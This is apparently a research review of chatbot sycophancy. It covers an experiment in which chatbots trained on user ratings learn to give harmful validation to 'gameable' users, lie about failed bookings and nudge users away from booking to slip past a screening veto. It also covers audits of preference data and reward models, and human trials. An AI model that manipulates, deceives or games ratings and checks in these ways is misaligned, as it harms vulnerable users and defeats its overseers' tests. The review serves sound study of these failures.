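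Because the word "gullible" might make gameable users too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues tested other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. When they removed the notes but left clear differences in how users wrote, the chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster. When the differences in wording were subtle, it struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but could do so easily after a second exchange. It also learned quickly when the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may at first make a model more careful.

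In the hardest version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. The researchers expect these rates to depend on the mix of users, since a chatbot that is unsure which kind it is talking to gains from validation only if enough users reward it.

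The colour test shows that a chatbot can exploit vulnerable users without recognising their vulnerability, because it can use any trait that correlates with approval. Removing diagnoses from the data given to a reward model would therefore be a limited safeguard, since many other clues would remain.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots on three public benchmarks, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a user's hint shifts the answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures how often a model completes a sentence in a toxic way.

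| Chatbot | Harm in therapy-talk | Quiz hints | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Very little | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | High | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2 per cent gameable | High for gameable users only | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with safety data added | Still high | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Two of the scores rose by about half when every user was gameable, so a company might have noticed that something was wrong. With 2 per cent gameable, it would have seen nothing wrong in the scores, because the benchmark prompts contain no sign of a gameable user and the chatbot had learned to behave normally without one. The harmful behaviour also carried over to problems that were new to the chatbot, and sometimes to other environments. For example, a chatbot trained on action-advice lied about bookings.

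In a reply to a comment on the blog post, the researchers guessed that the benchmark scores would be much worse if the prompts included the character traits of gameable users. Such a test has to reproduce the context in which the chatbot learned to misbehave, and outside evaluators usually don't have access to that context.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, yet the chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces a reply.

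### Safety data and a veto on harmful examples

One remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up to 75 per cent of the data, they reduced harm only slightly in some environments and did not solve the problem in therapy-talk. But they improved the benchmark scores (last row of the table), so a company relying on those benchmarks would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

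The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. The veto often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every environment, and the reasons for failure varied between environments.

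In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto model identified most of the harmful conversations, so those left in the training data were borderline at worst. The chatbot became harmful anyway. According to the researchers, slightly more indulgent replies still earned higher ratings than slightly stricter ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from that difference. Deleting the worst examples does not remove this incentive. Suppose two acceptable replies to the woman with the tablets both mention her psychiatrist, one firmly and the other in passing. If the second gets more thumbs-up ratings, training pushes the chatbot towards lighter mentions, and after many rounds it may not mention the psychiatrist at all.

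In the booking-assistance and action-advice tasks, the veto model often failed to recognise the harm. The researchers had told it that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The chatbot stopped inventing bookings but began to talk people out of booking, for instance by warning one user that subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. Users may never notice this kind of nudge, whereas they would eventually discover a false booking.

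The veto was more useful for checking finished replies than for filtering training data. In therapy-talk, it could have blocked most harmful replies before a user saw them, although by the end of training this would have meant blocking nearly everything the chatbot told gameable users. A company that filters its training data would therefore still need to check what the trained chatbot does.

### Users built to reward harm

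The simulated users rewarded harmful responses because their instructions specified their preferences. The experiment assumes that some people approve of validation that harms them, and tests how optimising for that approval affects the model. It doesn't address which users give feedback, because the simulation rated every conversation.

Williams and colleagues accept that their ratings do not represent real users in general, but argue that they are plausible for a minority, and that a minority is enough for targeting to happen. People like agreement, they often rate advice before its consequences arrive, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose. The researchers also point out that harm was not guaranteed, since the chatbot started out safe and could find harmful replies only through random variation in what it wrote. These are good reasons to think targeting can happen, but how often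 it does depends on how many real users rate this way and how consistently. The researchers agree that only experiments in real use could establish this.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) made a milder assumption, simulating an audience of 20 personas with ordinary biographies who chose the sales pitch, campaign message or social media post they preferred. They trained two models, each with about eight billion parameters, on the preferred texts, and harmful content increased in nine of ten cases. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. With one training method, the share of social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour rose from 1.60 to 1.86 per cent for one of the models, Qwen, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell.

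Approval from an ordinary audience can therefore push a model towards harm, but in this experiment the effect was much weaker than that of the ratings in therapy-talk. The tasks were also quite different from personal advice. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so some of what pleased the simulated audience evidently pleased human readers too.

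Simulated users may still be easier to please than real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first response onwards. Users this agreeable might reward validation too readily, but they might also be too easily satisfied with good advice, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

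### Gameable users and vulnerable users

A user can be gameable without being vulnerable, or the reverse. The gameable and non-gameable users in therapy-talk differed mainly in what they rewarded, not in how badly a harmful reply could hurt them. One non-gameable user was a nurse whose lottery habit had used up the savings for her training and distracted her on patient rounds. She was clearly vulnerable, but she wanted help to stop and would have rated the chatbot highly for offering it. The trained chatbot treated users like her well. The customers in booking-assistance were gameable but not especially vulnerable, since almost anyone would approve of a booking confirmation if they couldn't see that the booking had failed.

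The experiment therefore shows how a chatbot can come to harm people who approve of validation, but it gives no evidence on how many vulnerable people resemble the chef rather than the nurse. The distinction between being vulnerable and approving of validation is easy to miss in the research because the 2024 version calls an example user "vulnerable" and the 2025 version calls the same user "gameable".

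Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many people in therapy-like conversations would reward honesty. But they see reason to expect that some vulnerable users would reward harmful validation, because the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companion apps whose makers trained on user feedback. This suggests a link, but a few cases cannot show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

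### Larger models

Williams and colleagues trained models with up to 27 billion parameters and expect stronger training methods to produce more effective manipulation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found a more complicated pattern in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same environments, where half of the users were gameable, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

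In therapy-talk, larger models had much smaller gaps. The rank correlation between size and gap was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap. In action-advice and political-questions, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72, so larger models tended to do worse.

To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the tendency of larger models to do more harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy-talk only after they also added notes describing some users as easily influenced and removed the differences in writing style between the groups. Larger models seem to be more cautious when vulnerability is stated openly, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. Few people tell a chatbot they are easily persuaded, so ordinary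 conversations may be closer to action-advice.

The protection in therapy-talk came from earlier safety training rather than model size. Two seven-billion-parameter models without that training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful reply could spread only if it was among those five. The KTO method picked the best-rated conversations out of 160, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance to enter the training data. A company that selects the best-rated conversations from millions might run the same risk.

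Eshuijs and colleagues also found that, in both advice environments, simulated users gave lower ratings to replies with cautious phrases or suggestions to consult a professional, and tended to give higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. A chatbot that suggested the woman call her psychiatrist would probably have been rated lower here, but one that asked her what the dullness is like could have been rated higher without endorsing her plan. The ratings are a weak point, because a second language model agreed with them poorly. The harm scores are more reliable, because the three researchers rated 150 replies themselves and the judge model ranked the replies about as consistently as they did.

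### Real users

Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing a chatbot and retraining it on people's reactions would have been very expensive, and possibly unethical for conversations about addiction or violence. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback produced models that misled human evaluators on lower-stakes tasks. They argue that paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. The Wen study supports the general mechanism, but its evaluators were not rating advice about their own lives.

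The closest test with real users is Meta's training on heart reactions. Han and colleagues started from a model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any in the simulations, and found that rewards for hearts and for safety tended to conflict. Both versions trained to earn hearts scored lower on safety than the version that was not, even though their training still included a separate safety reward. But the changes in behaviour they describe were much milder than those in therapy-talk. Williams and colleagues used only user ratings for training in their main runs, so their results are a better guide to what those ratings reward than to what a company's full training process would produce.

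Better simulators could narrow the gap between the two kinds of study. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on logs of real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating at every turn. These simulators were more realistic than models only instructed to act as users, and their ratings worked as rewards for training a chatbot. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the therapy experiment with such simulators, with real users, or with a model as large as those leading companies deploy.

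## Audits of preference data and reward models

In the therapy experiment, simulated users approved of harmful validation because the researchers had instructed them to. Several preference datasets and reward models are public, so researchers can check whether real training data reward validation too. Their audits report three findings that are easy to confuse: sycophantic replies occur in a dataset, annotators prefer them to the alternatives, and reward models score them higher. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, if both replies in a pair flatter the user, an annotator who dislikes flattery cannot reject it. A reward model can also favour flattery more than the annotators whose choices it learned from.

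### The 2023 study of Anthropic's data

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered:

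P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight of that feature when the others are equal. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

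In a second test, Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model behind Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores of a reply that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure is partly due to an uneven comparison, because the corrections gave no explanation, while the sycophantic replies were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

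The effect of optimising against this reward model depended on the method. When the researchers drew up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes increasingly often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. The study therefore supports the modest claim that annotators and a reward model sometimes favour agreement over truth, and that optimisation can strengthen some kinds of sycophancy while weakening others.

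### What annotators prefer

An audit that measures only agreement cannot distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade both the user's claim and the reply. The grader first labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of three human raters 92 per cent of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it labelled the reply as inappropriate agreement when most of the raters did not, so the rates of inappropriate agreement it reports are probably somewhat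 high.

The researchers graded about 42,000 conversations from three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt and vote for one of two models' replies. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

Sycophantic replies were common in a sample from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The main grader found inappropriate agreement in 42 per cent of replies, and another grader found it in 31 per cent. Yet by the main grader's count, only about one pair in six contained one reply with inappropriate agreement and one without. Together these figures imply that both replies agreed inappropriately in roughly a third of pairs. In those pairs, the annotators' choices could not teach a model to avoid inappropriate agreement.

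When only one of two replies agreed inappropriately with the user, annotators leaned only slightly towards it. They chose it in about 58 per cent of such pairs in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, a steady 58 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.32. If 30 per cent of a model's replies endorsed a false belief, training on that gap would raise the share to about 37 per cent at β = 1 and about 60 per cent at β = 4. But these are raw comparisons, and the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways.

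Annotators reacted more strongly to replies that wrongly challenged a claim than to replies that wrongly accepted one. When only one reply in a pair wrongly challenged a claim, Chatbot Arena voters rejected that reply about three times in four. A chatbot that is unsure whether the user is right may therefore lose more approval by objecting than by agreeing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also broke the results down by type of claim. The table shows how often the more validating reply was preferred, minus how often the less validating one was preferred, in percentage points.

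| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own plans or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own self | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

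Much of the preference for validation comes from cases where the user was right. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators teach models to flatter. They add that a model trained on many valid claims could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and so agree with false claims too.

Chatbot Arena is the least reassuring of the three datasets. Its voters preferred validation more when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and the margin in favor of validation rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. The woman who has decided to stop taking her tablets tomorrow would meet both conditions. However, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 in HH-RLHF as the stakes rose, and it hardly changed in Community Alignment, so people don't consistently prefer more validation when more is at stake.

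Results for personal advice are also mixed. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, such as hedged suggestions, than rejected replies, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a later version of the study covered four datasets and again found higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred replies, but the differences were small.

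In this study, a reply can count as emotionally validating without endorsing the user's plan. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces another test of sycophancy, points out that the validation score flags any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Both replies to the woman with the tablets would probably be flagged. Accepting her framing would be closer to endorsing her plan, but the audit found no preference for replies that accept the user's framing. Annotators may not reward such replies, or they may rarely have seen any other kind. In the same study, chatbots accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of their replies to open-ended questions, compared with 60 per cent for human advice-givers.

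### Distorted self-beliefs and delusions

The most relevant part of the taxonomy from Bhattacharjee and colleagues covers users' beliefs about themselves. It separates beliefs that are plausible but out of proportion from beliefs that would worry a clinician, such as grandiosity, paranoia or conspiracies centred on the user's own life. In one example, five doctors have found a user healthy, and the user suspects the doctors are incompetent or hiding something. One reply began by calling the user an expert on their own body. The experts rated it borderline because it offered useful advice but accepted the user's reading of events. The better reply acknowledged the user's frustration, pointed out that agreement among five doctors is meaningful, and suggested that anxiety can cause real physical symptoms.

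The researchers published separate results on users' beliefs about themselves only for Community Alignment. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena also contained such beliefs, but too few comparisons involved unsupported ones to analyse. When the belief was unsupported, Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less validating reply by 7.7 points. Among annotators in the United States, the margin was 14.2 points for contested self-beliefs, based on only 267 comparisons from about 90 conversations. These are the clearest signs in any of the audits that annotators can reject validation of a user's doubtful self-image.

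The audit gives no separate rate for delusions. Its scheme can mark an unverifiable claim as distorted, such as a user's belief that large groups are plotting against them. But the published tables combine such claims with ordinary ones, such as that a boss shouted at the user that morning. For unverifiable self-beliefs as a whole, the American margin was +0.3 points, close to zero. If annotators strongly opposed validating delusions, a large number of everyday complaints could hide that opposition in the combined figure.

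None of the audits described here reports results for users in crisis. The closest category is high stakes, which the taxonomy defines to include health risks and the reinforcement of delusions, and results for that category differ across the datasets.

### What reward models score

A reward model might average out annotators' errors, or it might add its own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models on questions with known answers. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

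The oldest model did worst, but newer ones also often sided with users who were wrong. The model that led a prominent leaderboard for reward models did so 31 per cent of the time. Another recent model did so 58 per cent of the time, and sided with users almost every time they were right.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user, and deleting it. The method worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long or short answers. It failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. In most conversations, agreement is useful evidence that a reply is good, so harmful agreement is hard to isolate.

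They also found that when the right answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. The models also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. An honest reply about stopping medication often has to be tentative, because the chatbot lacks the person's history. It could therefore score lower than a confident endorsement even if the reward model did not favour agreement. The method for removing simple biases considerably reduced the penalty for uncertainty.

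The study shows that reward models can score a response that agrees with an error higher than one that tells the truth. It does not show that chatbots trained on these models learn to agree with errors. Nearly all its questions had checkable answers, so the rates it found may not apply to emotional conversations.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people. They took 100 prompts in which a user expresses an opinion and had a language model rewrite a reply to each, making it more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. By majority vote, three people preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models preferred it slightly less often. This effect is weaker than Fein and colleagues' results might suggest, perhaps because the rewrites added obvious flattery, such as praise for an insightful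 question, which many readers find irritating.

Despite similar overall rates, the reward models and the human majority chose differently in about 41 per cent of the pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples in which the sycophantic reply always lost, the disagreement rose to 44 per cent. The retraining made the models favour sycophancy less in general, but it did not bring them closer to human judgment about when agreement is welcome.

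Chatbots acting as judges favoured sycophancy far more than people or reward models did. Three leading chatbots of the time chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the same comparisons. Companies increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and a model trained this way can learn to validate users even if no person approved of that behaviour.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that such judges can encourage sycophancy. They had a language model write grading instructions for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because a judge that prioritised them seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, told the judge to reward replies that validate the user's views. The researchers then trained a small chatbot on each set of instructions, and another on a matching set that rewarded the opposite.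 Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in chatbots trained to favour the values and 36.9 per cent in those trained on the opposite. For supportiveness the difference was six points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions, so appealing values do not always lead to validation.

### Sycophancy from earlier training

Even if annotators and reward models favour agreement, they may not be the main reason chatbots are sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, a model learns to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate example answers. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy at every stage: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's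 opinions, and the social kind that Cheng and colleagues measured.

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points in one model, came from a stage that followed preference training and used automatically checkable rewards.

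Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each model and used it to score the training data. In the preference data, replies that won comparisons scored higher on average than replies that lost, in all three model families. But the fine-tuning data scored about as high overall as the preference data and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples. The most sycophantic individual datasets also came from fine-tuning.

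These results show that a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't prove that user approval caused it. They are less clear about the original source of the behaviour, because leading chatbots that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Human approval could have shaped those chatbots' answers, and the small models could have learned sycophancy from them. The three models also had no more than eight billion parameters, and their developers, unlike Meta with its use of hearts, did not train them repeatedly on live feedback.

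Validation can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of seven. A chatbot that validates people more when it has more information about them may therefore not have learned to do so from their ratings, which makes active selection harder to recognise from behaviour alone.

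### Annotators and the person who asked

Most of these audits measure the judgment of someone other than the person who needs help. Sharma and colleagues stress that the crowdworkers who judged replies to misconceptions did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and expected this to make their judgments more reliable. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the part of the user. The crowdworkers' choices seldom show which reply a vulnerable person would have chosen.

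Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its voters judge replies to their own prompts. Its large margin for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour endorsement more when they wrote the prompt. But the overall margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in their topics, replies, instructions and voters. People visit Chatbot Arena largely to compare models. Fewer than one conversation in ten there concerned the user's self-image, and the voting data do not identify vulnerable users.

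A rater's state at the time of rating could also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this effect and treats it as a separate problem from sycophancy. For example, someone might reject a careful reply because they are exhausted, not because they want agreement.

The audits therefore cannot distinguish underweighting from active selection, since both depend on what vulnerable people themselves approve of. In Community Alignment, annotators' choices counted against validating unsupported self-beliefs. A company that replaced annotators' comparisons with users' own ratings would lose that protection if people who hold such beliefs would choose differently.

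## Randomised experiments on whether people prefer validation

Annotators mostly judge replies to problems that aren't their own. In an experiment, researchers can instead ask people to bring a real problem, randomly assign each person a validating or a more candid assistant, and compare the ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their ratings comes from the assistant.

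### Approval compared with disapproval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The rates for general advice count only replies that took an explicit stance, which made up less than a third of a typical model's answers.

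Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States, described in their 2025 preprint. In each of two experiments, about 800 people imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply that either affirmed the poster or sided with the readers who had blamed the poster. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

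The table shows how far the affirming version raised or lowered each answer, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Answer | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
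| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

People rated the affirming version higher on every measure of approval, and it left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

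Whether reduced willingness to repair is harmful depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had blamed the poster, so not apologising is plausibly a worse outcome. In the live chats, no outsider judged the conflict, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. Some participants were probably in the right, and the disapproving chatbot would have told them they were wrong. The drop of 0.49 points may therefore combine false reassurance from the validating chatbot with undeserved guilt from the disapproving one.

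The comparison also limits what a company can learn from the approval ratings. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as quiet agreement. Someone who dislikes hearing that their conduct is morally unacceptable doesn't necessarily want flattery. Neither version resembled the warm but candid reply to the woman who wants to stop her tablets.

Tone does not explain the result. One experiment independently varied the reply's verdict and its style, which was either warm or machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, whether they wanted to return or how they viewed the dispute. In another experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. These participants trusted it more and rated it higher, but the affirming reply influenced both groups about equally.

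### Choosing between agreement, neutrality and challenge

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They built three assistants from GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. One agreed with the user, one questioned the user's reasoning, and one set out several perspectives without taking a side. They had to run the neutral assistant's answers through a second model to remove leftover validation.

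In the choice experiment, 500 people each discussed a personal situation briefly with three assistants, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The assistants were unlabelled and came in random order. The agreeing assistant was picked by 54.6 per cent of participants, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

If the Bradley–Terry model extends to three options, these shares mean that the agreeing assistant would beat either rival about 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of between 0.8 and 1. The 58 per cent preference among HH-RLHF's annotators corresponds to a gap of only 0.32. With the larger gap, a model that endorsed a false belief in 30 per cent of its replies would do so in about half of them after training at β = 1. The conversion is rough because people chose between whole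 conversations and the rivals showed unusually little warmth towards the user's views. The larger gap does fit the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour endorsement more when the problem is their own.

Participants who picked the agreeing assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. A company that recorded only the votes could easily mistake the agreeing assistant, the clear winner, for the better adviser, and would overlook the 45 per cent who preferred something else.

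First impressions might wear off, so the researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. In three of the groups, each person had 12 conversations with the same version of the assistant, on topics where uncritical agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. A fourth group had no assistant. People with the agreeing version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with either of the other two versions. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

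The agreeing version had small but measurable downsides. Over the three weeks, satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the agreeing version and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.20). People with the agreeing version also came closer to treating the assistant as equal to friends and family for personal advice (d = 0.19). They did not spend less time with others, and their general mood was no different. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants earned a bonus for finishing, so the trial can't show whether people would have come back unpaid.

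People's stated preferences would have predicted little of this. Ibrahim and colleagues separately surveyed 228 people, who valued emotional support and reassurance far more from someone close to them than from an AI system. But when 391 other people talked to an assistant, they rated the agreeing version higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on reassurance about their own worth (d = 0.73), and about the same on practical advice.

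### Does more validation beat an ordinary assistant?

A company considering a more validating update compares it with its current model rather than with a critical one. Three of the experiments allow that comparison, and people did not clearly prefer the more validating version in any of them.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed it more and were more willing to use it again. People who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The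 model with no special instructions was close to the validating chatbot on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

Hall and Hart's result also depends on which signal a company uses. Participants rated the validating chatbot higher and had a stronger wish to return to it, but they wrote more to the challenging one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and told a soft and a hard sycophantic version to validate the user to different degrees. The baseline had no special instructions. On survey questions where the user states a view, the objective version agreed 54.8 per cent of the time, the baseline 71.7 per cent and the hard sycophantic version 89.5 per cent. The baseline was already well above the 50 per cent that an even split would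 give.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the baseline, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the baseline on any of these measures, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

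On a test of common misconceptions in which a user pushed back, the hard sycophantic version ended with the right answer only 8.7 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for the baseline and 81.9 per cent for the objective version. Participants discussed other subjects and never saw those failures, so they did not knowingly choose an unreliable assistant, but their ratings did not indicate that it was unreliable.

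Participants rated the objective version lower, and it brought them little visible benefit. They changed their opinions about as often with every version. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent with the baseline, although that finding weakened after a correction for the number of tests. In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added an average of about 15 words, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably. The number of exchanges was similar across versions in both experiments, so a company that tracked only conversation length would have seen no preference.

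The instructions changed both manner and agreement, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell which one people disliked. The large gap in respect suggests that manner played some part. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately and found that it had little effect, but their warm critical responses still told people flatly that they were in the wrong.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is by far the largest of the three comparisons, with 1,510 participants and 10,022 recorded conversations. Each participant made ten decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, talked to one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in that leaning before others, and made the rest without talking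 to a chatbot.

The extra instruction raised the share of arguments that supported the person's leaning from 62 to 77 per cent. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, from an average of 65 per cent, though this last difference was only marginally significant. The request had real consequences, because the researchers carried it out for a random 1 per cent of participants. The underlying model had a much larger effect on these requests. Participants asked to keep GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points.

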